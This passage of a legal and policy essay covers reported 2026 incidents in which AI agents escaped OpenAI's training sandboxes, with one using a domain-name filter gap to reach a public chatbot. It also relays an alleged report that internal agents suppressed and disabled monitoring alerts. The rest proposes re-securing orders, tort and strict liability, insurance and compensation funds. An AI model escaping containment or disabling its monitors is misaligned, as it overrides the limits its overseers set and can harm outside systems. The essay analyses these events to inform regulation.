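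On 20 September, another agent got out during a training search task in which it was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter on domain-name lookups, which translate web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own system to look for other gaps. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed in offline environments on 1 October, after 11 days.

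OpenAI published further rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs without live internet access. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack the containment continually, and it reviews each model before moving it from research to internal use or release.

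These measures are serious and go further than any American law now in force requires. But the September escape came two months after the July one, so the first round of repairs had left another way out. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order, and in July nobody at OpenAI knew for days that there was anything to stop. According to Boone, the complaint also alleges that in early October OpenAI reported that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

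The larger weakness is that OpenAI set the conditions for restarting, decided whether it had met them and gave itself permission. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). FirstEnergy would probably have judged itself ready to restart before the nuclear regulator did. OpenAI seems to accept part of this point. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, meaning full arguments from evidence like those that nuclear operators write, though it concedes that matching their rigour will be hard.

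### A re-securing order, step by step

A legislature could combine the inspector's power to stop an activity with the nuclear regulator's power to approve a restart. After a serious containment failure, an order might read as follows.

1. Contain the failure. The developer stops the test and anything else that relies on the same weak point, and cuts off the credentials the agents could have seen. The order takes effect at once, and any appeal comes later.
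2. Preserve the evidence. The developer copies its logs, agent transcripts and affected machines before it rebuilds them. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board by accident in July when it rebuilt its package service. Park, writing for Forkast, reports that 15 Republican state attorneys general later sent the company a formal demand to preserve evidence. By then the board was long gone.
3. Find the cause. The developer has to explain how the model got out, and also who approved the test, which warnings they had and why they went ahead. If it can't explain the escape, the regulator should assume that every similar sandbox has the same flaw.
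4. Repair the damage. This includes the victims' systems as well as the developer's own, so the developer hands over its logs and pays for the work. It also looks for other routes of the same kind, such as the domain-name gap that it missed before September.
5. Test the repair independently. Outsiders attack the sandbox from within, using the same model with its safeguards reduced.
6. Get permission to resume. The regulator allows a few copies at first, then more, and keeps the power to stop them. Outside assessments continue for some years.

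The fifth step is harder than it looks. Suppose a sandbox has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting any one agent out. That sounds safe, but with 1,200 agents running, as in July, the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70 per cent.

Testers would need about 3,000 runs without an escape to be 95 per cent confident that the risk per run is no higher than 1 in 1,000. This holds only if each agent works alone, but these agents left one another notes. Testers should therefore run them in large groups, and the regulator should require several independent barriers rather than rely too heavily on any single number, so that one forgotten gap is not enough for an agent to escape.

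If a thief has copied the weights, only part of this order is useful, because stopping the developer's tests does nothing about the copy. The regulator could still forbid the developer from storing a more capable model on the same system until outside testers have tried and failed to break in, and order the warnings and software repairs in the meantime.

### Who certifies the repair, and who pays

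The outside tester should report its findings, and the regulator should decide whether to allow the restart. If the tester decides, the developer has a strong incentive to hire a lenient one, and the Facebook case shows that this can go wrong even with a respectable firm. The regulator could choose the tester from an approved list and collect the fee from the developer. The regulator would need its own technical staff to understand the report. A statutory right of access to models would make testers less dependent on developers' goodwill.

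Charging the developer for the regulator's work has plenty of precedent. American nuclear operators pay nearly all of their regulator's budget through fees, and since 2012 British safety inspectors have charged businesses by the hour when they find a serious breach of the law. The developer should also pay victims' repair costs. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments, and that argument is particularly strong for the administrators of a free code library.

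The halt itself will usually be the biggest cost. If stopping frontier work costs a developer $20 million a day in idle computers and lost time, an 11-day pause costs $220 million, or 220 times California's maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. At that rate, a two-year halt like the one at Davis-Besse would cost about $14.6 billion, and rivals would by then be several generations of models ahead. This gives a company a very strong reason to secure its sandbox, but also to hide an escape, and a discount on a fine of a few million dollars won't be enough to make it report one.

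The order should therefore halt only what safety requires. OpenAI could have halted its cyberattack tests in July without withdrawing ChatGPT, which people and businesses rely on and which played no part in the attack. The regulator should also have a deadline for testing each repair, perhaps two weeks, and should first test repairs by companies that reported their own failures. If it finds a repair inadequate, the halt should continue. A developer that cannot make an adequate repair within two years probably shouldn't be running the halted tests.

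Supporters of rapid development object that any halt helps competitors, especially China. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reports. The objection is strongest when one company stops alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI makes the same complaint about its own pauses and wants all developers to show that their safeguards work before they pass agreed levels of capability. A national law would remove the disadvantage among American companies. It would not bind Chinese ones, but a halt of a few weeks is unlikely to decide the race, and an American model that escapes or is stolen could help China's developers more.

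## Paying those who are harmed

Halting an unsafe test does not compensate people it has already hurt. They usually have to sue under tort law, which lets injured people claim money from whoever wronged them. In the United States, state judges have made most of this law case by case, and very little of it mentions AI. A victim's chances of winning compensation depend heavily on whether somebody stole the model or the model got out by itself.

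### A hospital attacked with a stolen model

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model. Eight months later, an extortion gang uses the copy to break into a Californian hospital and lock its computers. The hospital loses $40 million over three weeks of cancelled operations. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital, and the delay leaves her disabled. The police never find the gang, so the patient and the hospital both sue the developer for negligence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach actually caused their loss and was closely enough connected to it for the law to hold the developer liable.

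The duty of care should be the easiest part of a victim's claim to establish. In 2001 Robert Stevens, a newspaper photo editor in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax posted to his workplace. His widow accused the federal government and Battelle, a research institute, of guarding their anthrax badly. Both replied that they had no special relationship with Stevens and were not liable for a stranger's crime, according to WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008). The Florida Supreme Court held in 2008 that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to stop anyone from taking and spreading it. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011, before any court had decided whether it had been careless.

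Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* applies the same reasoning to stored weights. Courts often find that the holder of a dangerous thing owed a duty of care if someone stole it and severe harm was highly foreseeable. Developers have published many warnings about what their models could do in the wrong hands, so they could hardly claim that such harm was unforeseeable.

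A breach of duty is harder to prove because most of the evidence is in the developer's files. A court can order the developer to hand them over, and a written security standard or an audit that criticized its security would help the claimants a great deal. But the claimants must also show that the particular lapse allowed the theft. If the developer failed to encrypt its stored weights, but the thief was an engineer who would have had the keys, encryption would not have prevented the theft.

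The claim will probably fail because it will be hard to prove that the theft led to the harm at the hospital. In the anthrax case, investigators used genetic markers to link the posted spores to a flask in an army laboratory, although a scientific panel later found the match less conclusive than the FBI had. By contrast, the hospital's records show which commands the gang ran but probably not which model wrote them. Even if the gang used the stolen copy, the developer can argue that the gang could have done the same with a model anyone can download.

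Statistics may not help either. Suppose gangs disabled ten hospitals a year before the theft and fourteen a year after it, and nothing else changed. The theft then caused about four of the fourteen attacks, so the chance that it caused any particular one is

4 ÷ 14 ≈ 29 per cent.

A civil claimant normally has to show that the defendant's lapse more likely than not caused the harm. All fourteen hospitals would therefore lose, even though the lapse disabled four of them. A hospital could win on statistics alone only if the theft more than doubled the number of attacks.

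Courts have sometimes relaxed this rule. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court ruled on claims by women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that caused cancer in some daughters. Nobody could tell which manufacturer's pills each mother had taken, so the court let the women recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. On the same reasoning, a court could make the developer pay 29 per cent of each hospital's loss. But every DES manufacturer had sold the same harmful drug, whereas ten of the fourteen attacks did not involve the stolen model, and courts have rarely extended *Sindell* to other products.

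The patient also has to prove that the delay disabled her. After criminals locked the computers of Düsseldorf's university hospital in 2020, an ambulance took a woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors investigated a possible negligent homicide but dropped the case because they could not show that she would have lived without the delay.

The developer will then blame the gang but, as in *Yukon*, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose whole duty was to guard against crime. Here, though, there were two crimes, months apart and perhaps committed by different people, so a judge might accept that the developer should be liable for the theft but think the attack on the hospital too remote.

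If the patient gets past these obstacles, the law will compensate her injury. The hospital may still get nothing, because American courts generally refuse negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began to leak, and thousands of households moved out for months. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to the leak to recover damages. The farmers near Pirbright who could not sell their healthy animals lost their case for much the same reason.

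The hospital has a better argument than those businesses did, because the gang disabled the hospital's own machines. If the attack ruined equipment, the hospital can claim for the equipment and for the income it lost as a result. Courts disagree about whether locked or deleted data count as damaged property.

### The same hospital and an escaped agent

Suppose instead that nobody stole anything, but an agent escaped while the developer was testing a model's hacking ability, entered the same hospital and locked the same computers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung described a similar case in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), two years before the Hugging Face intrusion. In their example, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which gets out of the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought existing negligence law could plausibly make the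 company pay.

The duty is clearer because the developer created the danger. If there were earlier escapes, or the monitoring was off, the claimants also have good evidence of carelessness. The developer cannot blame a criminal. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) explains that, under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI also cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts points out that the law does not create strict liability, and that defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability.

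The two claims differ most on causation. The developer's logs should show which agent entered the hospital and what it did there. If the developer kept no logs, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) may help the claimants. In that case, a father and his young son drowned, unseen, in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have witnessed them. A developer that switched off its monitoring has likewise deprived the victims of evidence.

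The table gives invented odds for each step of the patient's claim, to show how much the weakest step matters. Each figure assumes that she has succeeded at the steps above it.

| What the patient must establish | Stolen weights | Escaped agent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owed her a duty | 80% | 95% |
| It was careless | 60% | 80% |
| Its carelessness led to her injury | 10% | 90% |
| No later crime excuses it | 75% | 100% |
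| The law compensates her loss | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of winning | 3% | 62% |

Victims of escaped agents have mostly lost staff time, which is much harder to get compensation for than medical costs. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million and to publish the agents' records, but he made neither request through a lawsuit, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that he later said he had no plans to sue.

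A lawsuit would have faced two obstacles. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against a former employee who had sent thousands of unwanted emails through Intel's system, because the emails had not damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face could argue that its case is different because it had to rebuild machines, but if an agent only looked around, its victim would have little to claim for. The federal hacking statute lets victims recover the cost of responding to an intrusion, but it requires intent, and Foley Hoag's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) notes that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. The statute also bars claims for the negligent design of software.

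Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could close this gap by recognising a new duty to take care that a model does not do anything that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it. The victim could then recover the money it spent investigating an intrusion and protecting itself, without proving that anyone meant to break in.

### When a malfunction is evidence of carelessness

Ramakrishnan would also make carelessness easier to prove by building on the legal rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say what the warehouse's staff had done wrong, but the court held that barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless someone has been careless.

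Under the proposal, a claimant who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned could put the case to a jury without other evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the claimant but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken care. Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction: the model did something seriously unlawful and harmful by human standards, or it violated a clear safety expectation held by users or outsiders.

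An agent that escapes a test and breaks into a hospital's computer systems meets either definition. This would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers, own shares in them or need access to their systems. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining its software.

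The rule does little for people harmed by a stolen model. A model that follows a gang's orders to attack a hospital has not malfunctioned, and the theft alone does not show that the developer was careless, because some thieves can defeat good security.

### The test for abnormally dangerous activities

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. To decide what else qualifies, they often consult the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and professors. The Second Restatement's test, published in 1977, lists six factors for judges to weigh together. These factors give different results for storing a dangerous model's weights and for testing its hacking ability with its safeguards reduced.

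| Factor | Storing the weights | Running the test |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Disputed, since nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights | Fairly strong since July 2026, though the harm so far is to computer systems |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Strong if the model could help make a biological weapon | Uncertain, because it depends on where an agent goes |
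| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Strong against leading states, weak against ordinary thieves | Weak if the test could run offline |
| The activity is not in common usage | Strong until the public can download an equal model | Strong |
| The place is unsuitable | Weak, because a thief can carry a copy anywhere | Strong if the test has a route to the internet |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Weak for a widely useful model | Weak, since tests reveal dangers before release |

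The Third Restatement, published in 2010, reduced these to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. This helps claimants because a developer can no longer defend itself simply by pointing to its model's social value. But a claimant must meet both requirements to win. Ramakrishnan expects the common-usage requirement to become harder to satisfy as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

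The third of the original factors creates an awkward choice for claimants. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked thousands of gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a yard near Chicago. The yard's owner had to pay almost $1 million for the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that shipped the chemical. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability. Acrylonitrile does not corrode through a well-maintained tank, so careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, and the court saw no reason negligence law could not deal with it.

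OpenAI could make the same argument about its sandbox. If Thallam and Klonick are right that ordinary precautions would have prevented the summer's failures, a negligence claim is strong and the case for strict liability is weak. The case for strict liability becomes strong, and a negligence claim weak, if future models can escape from a well-run sandbox.

### The argument over strict liability

Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that the reversal has already happened. According to Porcaro, developers themselves describe models that are rapidly getting better at hacking and safeguards that can never be perfect. Strict liability is meant for dangers that remain despite every precaution. It would also spare juries from working out what careful AI research looks like. The company that hosts a model and whoever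 uses it could each be liable for a victim's whole loss, and could then argue between themselves about how to divide it.

Porcaro concedes that the claim would not be a "slam-dunk", because courts developed the doctrine for physical harm to people and property, not for lost money or stolen data. The disabled patient would qualify, but Hugging Face might not. Porcaro thinks that judges could extend the doctrine, particularly where a cyberattack causes physical harm, or that state legislatures could do so.

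In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil worries that a court deciding a negligence claim would ask whether a developer had followed standard safety practice, but probably not whether it should have built the model at all. After a car accident, a court likewise asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk. Nobody yet knows how to make such models reliably safe, so standard practice may not be enough. A developer that has to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to hold the model back when even the best safeguards are too weak, and it knows more about those safeguards than any regulator does.

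Weil would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for near misses that reveal a risk of catastrophe. If a developer can pay at most $10 billion, a trillion-dollar disaster costs it no more than a $10 billion one. Courts could make the developer pay for the larger risk in advance by awarding punitive damages after smaller incidents. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages of up to $10 billion each could account for a $10 trillion disaster, but with only ten near misses they could account for at most $100 billion.

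American law makes it difficult to penalize near misses through punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If an intrusion costs its victim $2 million, a court could therefore usually add less than $20 million, however close the agents came to causing a disaster. A legislature could more easily penalize near misses through fines.

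The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a model law that would apply strict liability only when an incident causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The law would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let victims sue the developer directly. The hospital might qualify as critical infrastructure. The intrusion at Hugging Face would almost certainly fall below the threshold, so Hugging Face would still have to rely on existing law.

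Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful. He added that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would do harm, because a developer that pays for every injury but collects only part of the benefit it creates will make its models refuse useful requests, such as questions about safe doses of medicine.

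That objection is strong for products but weaker for security failures. Nobody benefits when a model is stolen or escapes, so a rule limited to those events would give a developer little reason to make its chatbot less helpful. The rule would still burden a careful developer robbed by a foreign state, and might discourage developers from sharing weights with outside safety researchers. Whether that is fair depends on whether a company that profits from something dangerous should also pay for harm that results from bad luck, as the Alaska court thought it should for explosives.

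Ramakrishnan also warns that strict liability gives a company a stronger reason not to collect evidence that could link its model to harm, because it must pay for any harm traced to the model. Negligence law at least allows a jury to treat poor record-keeping as carelessness. A strict-liability statute would therefore need a separate duty to keep logs.

Strict liability also doesn't make harm easier to trace to its source. In the table of odds above, removing the need to prove carelessness raises the patient's chance of winning from 62 to 77 per cent after an escape, but only from 3 to 5 per cent after a theft. Weil accepts that liability works poorly when the chain of causes is long and complicated. Strict liability would be a useful addition for containment failures, but most people harmed with stolen weights would still go unpaid.

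### Stolen data and the right to sue

People whose personal data leak from an AI company face a different obstacle, since most of them have not yet lost any money. US federal courts can hear claims only from people with a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for this error because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their reports and a risk of future harm was not enough by itself.

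Lower courts have applied this thinking to data breaches differently. In 2021 one appeals court ruled that a restaurant customer whose card details hackers might have taken could not sue, because he had cancelled his cards and nobody had misused them. The following year another let a former employee sue after an extortion gang had posted her data on the dark web. A class action filed in December 2025 against OpenAI and Mixpanel, a data-analytics supplier, alleges "a lifetime risk of identity theft", according to Top Class Actions (2025). Federal judges have doubted this type of injury most. Notion's customers would have a stronger case if someone published their AI chats, because the law has long treated the exposure of private matters as an injury.

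Claimants can sometimes avoid the problem by suing in a state court, where the federal rule does not apply. California also lets people claim between about $100 and $800 each, without proving a loss, if a business's poor security exposes certain types of personal data. European law is more generous. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear that stolen data will be misused can itself be damage that deserves compensation, in a case that arose after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency.

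### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. It explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

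Under the directive, only individuals and those who take over their claims, such as heirs and insurers, can seek compensation. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property unless it is used only for work. They can also recover for destroyed or corrupted data that is not used professionally, including the cost of restoring family photographs wiped by a faulty program. The directive does not cover pure economic loss or breaches of privacy, so they cannot claim if a thief merely copies the photographs.

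A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. A manufacturer is also responsible for failing to supply security updates that remain within its control. If a hacker exploits a defect, that does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A court must presume a defect if the company defies an order to disclose relevant evidence. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

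These rules would remove several of the obstacles in the American hospital case, but they probably do not apply to the developer. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A developer could make that claim about an unreleased model that escaped from a test, or a copy stolen from its servers. Ramakrishnan finds the same gap in American product law, which covers only products that someone has sold or distributed. Yet *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that the risks of theft and escape arise while a model is still in development. A disabled patient in Europe might do better to sue the maker of any flawed software that let the gang into the hospital's systems.

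The hospital itself cannot use the directive. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped businesses as well as individuals with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to what its system did. The hospital would still have had to prove that the stolen model was the one used in the attack. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European hospital must therefore rely on national law, and its chances vary by country. German courts restrict claims for pure economic loss roughly as American courts do, while French courts are much more willing to allow them.

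## Liability caps, insurance and compensation funds

A victim who wins in court collects only what the defendant can pay. A developer that cannot pay the full damages it owes is called judgment-proof. Even before an accident, such a developer has little reason to spend money avoiding damages it would never have to pay.

### What a bankrupt developer cannot pay

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and better security would halve that chance. The improvement is worth

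0.5% × $1 trillion = $5 billion a year to the public, but only

0.5% × $50 billion = $250 million a year to the company.

The company will therefore turn down security that costs $300 million a year, although the public would gain almost 17 times that amount. The law deters the company as if it could do at most $50 billion of harm. Strict liability doesn't help, because it makes the company liable more often but doesn't increase the amount it can pay. After a disaster, the victims would share at most $50 billion, or five cents for every dollar they had lost. They would probably get less, because lenders with a claim on specific assets are paid first, and the victims share what is left with unpaid suppliers.

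Whether real developers are in this position depends on the size of the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that themselves, but Trout, who works for an AI insurance start-up, thought it would bankrupt most of the younger developers. These mid-2025 estimates are already out of date for at least one company, Anthropic, which now has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, so if it collapsed, its suppliers could be making claims alongside the victims.

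For scale, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's $131 billion would just about cover the hurricane damage, but less than 1% of the pandemic's cost.

### How American reactor owners share the cost

The nuclear industry had this problem first. In the early years of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers had no record of accidents from which to work out a price. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which made reactor owners carry insurance and limited what they could owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current layers of payment for an accident at a large reactor:

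| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Site insurance | The operator's insurers | $500 million |
| Shared payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| 5 per cent surcharge | The same owners | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The first layer is the most liability insurance that private companies will sell for one site. It is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second layer costs nothing until an accident happens. Then every reactor owner in the country pays an equal share for each reactor it owns, even if it did nothing wrong. The industry owes nothing above the cap. Congress would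 have to decide whether to give victims more relief, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from.

The money could also arrive slowly. No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the whole second layer would take more than six years. Before payments can exceed 15 per cent of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

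No American accident has gone beyond the first layer. The worst was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers had money available by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, and they advanced living expenses on the spot, which no ordinary lawsuit could have done. But the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor would count separately. Critics call the difference a subsidy, since reactor owners don't pay for the risk above the cap.

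The act also channels liability to the operator. A reactor accident might be the fault of the reactor's designer, a valve manufacturer or a maintenance contractor. Without channelling, each would need its own insurance against the same accident, and insurers would have to split the limited money they can risk on one event among overlapping policies. Victims would spend years working out whom to sue. Under Price-Anderson, the operator's insurance and the shared pool compensate victims no matter who was at fault. Most other countries with nuclear power go further and let victims sue only the operator.

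After a severe release, the operator also gives up most of its legal defences. The insurance covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, but the scheme excludes claims arising from an act of war. A reactor owner could not spend years arguing that a saboteur really caused the harm, whereas a developer whose weights had been stolen would probably make that argument about the thief.

### A nuclear bargain for AI developers

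Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar bargain for AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A statute could define these by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the people and systems affected. Only the developer would be liable, up to a cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

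The cap is less generous to developers than it sounds, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay. A cap well above the company's own resources, backed by compulsory insurance, would leave victims better off. Trout also argues that the threat of paying much more than about $200 billion would not make a company more careful, but would only make it cut back its activities, including some useful ones.

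Compulsory insurance is also meant to correct for developers underestimating the danger. The developers that grow fastest are likely to be those that underestimate it most, because more cautious ones hold back. Insurance premiums make even an optimistic founder, who could otherwise ignore a distant disaster, pay for the risk every year.

The nuclear precedent supports part of this. American Nuclear Insurers, the only pool that sells the site insurance, sends specialist engineers to inspect each reactor and charges more for those it rates badly. A 1981 study inferred from its premiums that the insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. The regulator's 1992 review of what had actually happened showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

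The bargain transfers less well in other respects. Price-Anderson spreads the cost over 95 reactors, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. If eight developers shared a $200 billion cap equally, each would owe $25 billion. Insurers could cover perhaps a tenth of the total, and Trout would have the government cover risks that no insurer can take, so taxpayers would bear much of the cost in the worst case. Insurance would also cost far more. In the later paper, Trout reports from conversations with insurers that a few might sell a frontier developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured. At that rate, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, compared with about $1.1 million for a nuclear operator.

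Channelling also has a drawback. If only developers were liable, a cloud company that carelessly let a thief copy a developer's weights would owe the victims nothing. The developer could write security requirements into its contract with the cloud company, but a small developer might lack the bargaining power to get them. Including events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe also doesn't fit a compensation scheme, because a near miss may leave nobody to compensate.

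The largest difficulty is proof. A radiation victim can point to a known release from a known reactor, although even then it is often hard to show that it caused a particular cancer. A hospital attacked with a stolen model has no known source to point to, so the bargain would mainly help victims of an escaped agent.

### A cap that careless polluters lose

The nuclear cap protects a reckless operator as fully as a careful one. The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 avoids this. It makes the company responsible for a spill pay for the clean-up and certain economic losses, even if the company was not at fault. The act caps what the company pays, and in 2010 the cap for an offshore well was $75 million plus the full cost of the clean-up. But the company loses the cap if it or a contractor caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety, construction or operating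 rules. It also loses the cap if it fails to report the spill or refuses to cooperate with the clean-up. After Deepwater Horizon, BP said it would not rely on the cap.

A similar rule would strengthen most of the duties discussed so far. A developer that met its security standard and reported a theft on time would have its liability capped, while one that ran its tests with the monitoring switched off, or concealed a breach, would face unlimited liability. Unlimited liability is a much larger threat than a $1 million fine, at least for a company with enough money to pay.

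The drawback of lifting the cap whenever a rule was broken is that claimants can find a broken rule after almost any serious accident. Insurers could not be confident that the cap would hold, so they would charge as if there were no cap. A narrower exception, limited to breaches that the company's managers knew or should have known about, would keep more of the cap's benefit.

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay claims that the company doesn't. Much of its money has come from a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil. A fisherman with a spoiled catch first asks the company to pay. If it hasn't settled within 90 days, he can claim from the fund, which can then try to recover the money from the company. The fund also pays for spills whose source nobody can identify.

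That last feature would be useful when model weights are stolen. A fund financed by a levy on frontier developers could pay people harmed with AI without establishing whose model the criminals had used. It could even pay in proportion to the probability that the theft caused the harm, giving each of the fourteen hospitals in the earlier example 29 per cent of its loss. Someone would still have to estimate how many attacks the theft had added, which would be contentious because added attacks are harder to identify than an oil slick.

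A fund also weakens deterrence if every developer pays the same levy regardless of its security. The levy could be higher for developers that do badly in inspections, and the fund should always be able to recover its payments from a developer it later identifies as responsible.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. This would give developers a stronger reason to care about one another's security. The proposal is based on the state guaranty system for insurance, in which the surviving insurers pay a failed insurer's policyholders. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

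Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $200 billion of harm. The other developers owe the remaining $150 billion, and one with a 20 per cent share pays $30 billion for an accident it did not cause. Friedman expects this risk to make developers share safety tools, agree on minimum practices and accept outside audits. Congress could exempt those agreements from competition law. Price-Anderson's second layer works the same way, but limits the contribution to about $158 million per reactor.

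After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. They began to police each other by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. In one case, after a utility's managers ignored its warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

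But most of those reactor owners were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could show each other their plants without losing business. AI developers compete intensely, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. OpenAI took days to find out what its own agents were doing in July 2026, and a rival could not have found out without deep access to its systems. Developers would probably have to pay a neutral inspector to police them, as the reactor owners do through their institute. Competitors might also use an agreement to slow down as an excuse to keep out newcomers.

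The proposal could also penalise careful developers. Computing power, model size and revenue measure how big a developer is, so a large company with excellent security would owe more than a small one with terrible security. A careful developer could do little to reduce its share except shrink. Including independent security test results in the formula would be fairer and would reward the behaviour the scheme is meant to encourage.

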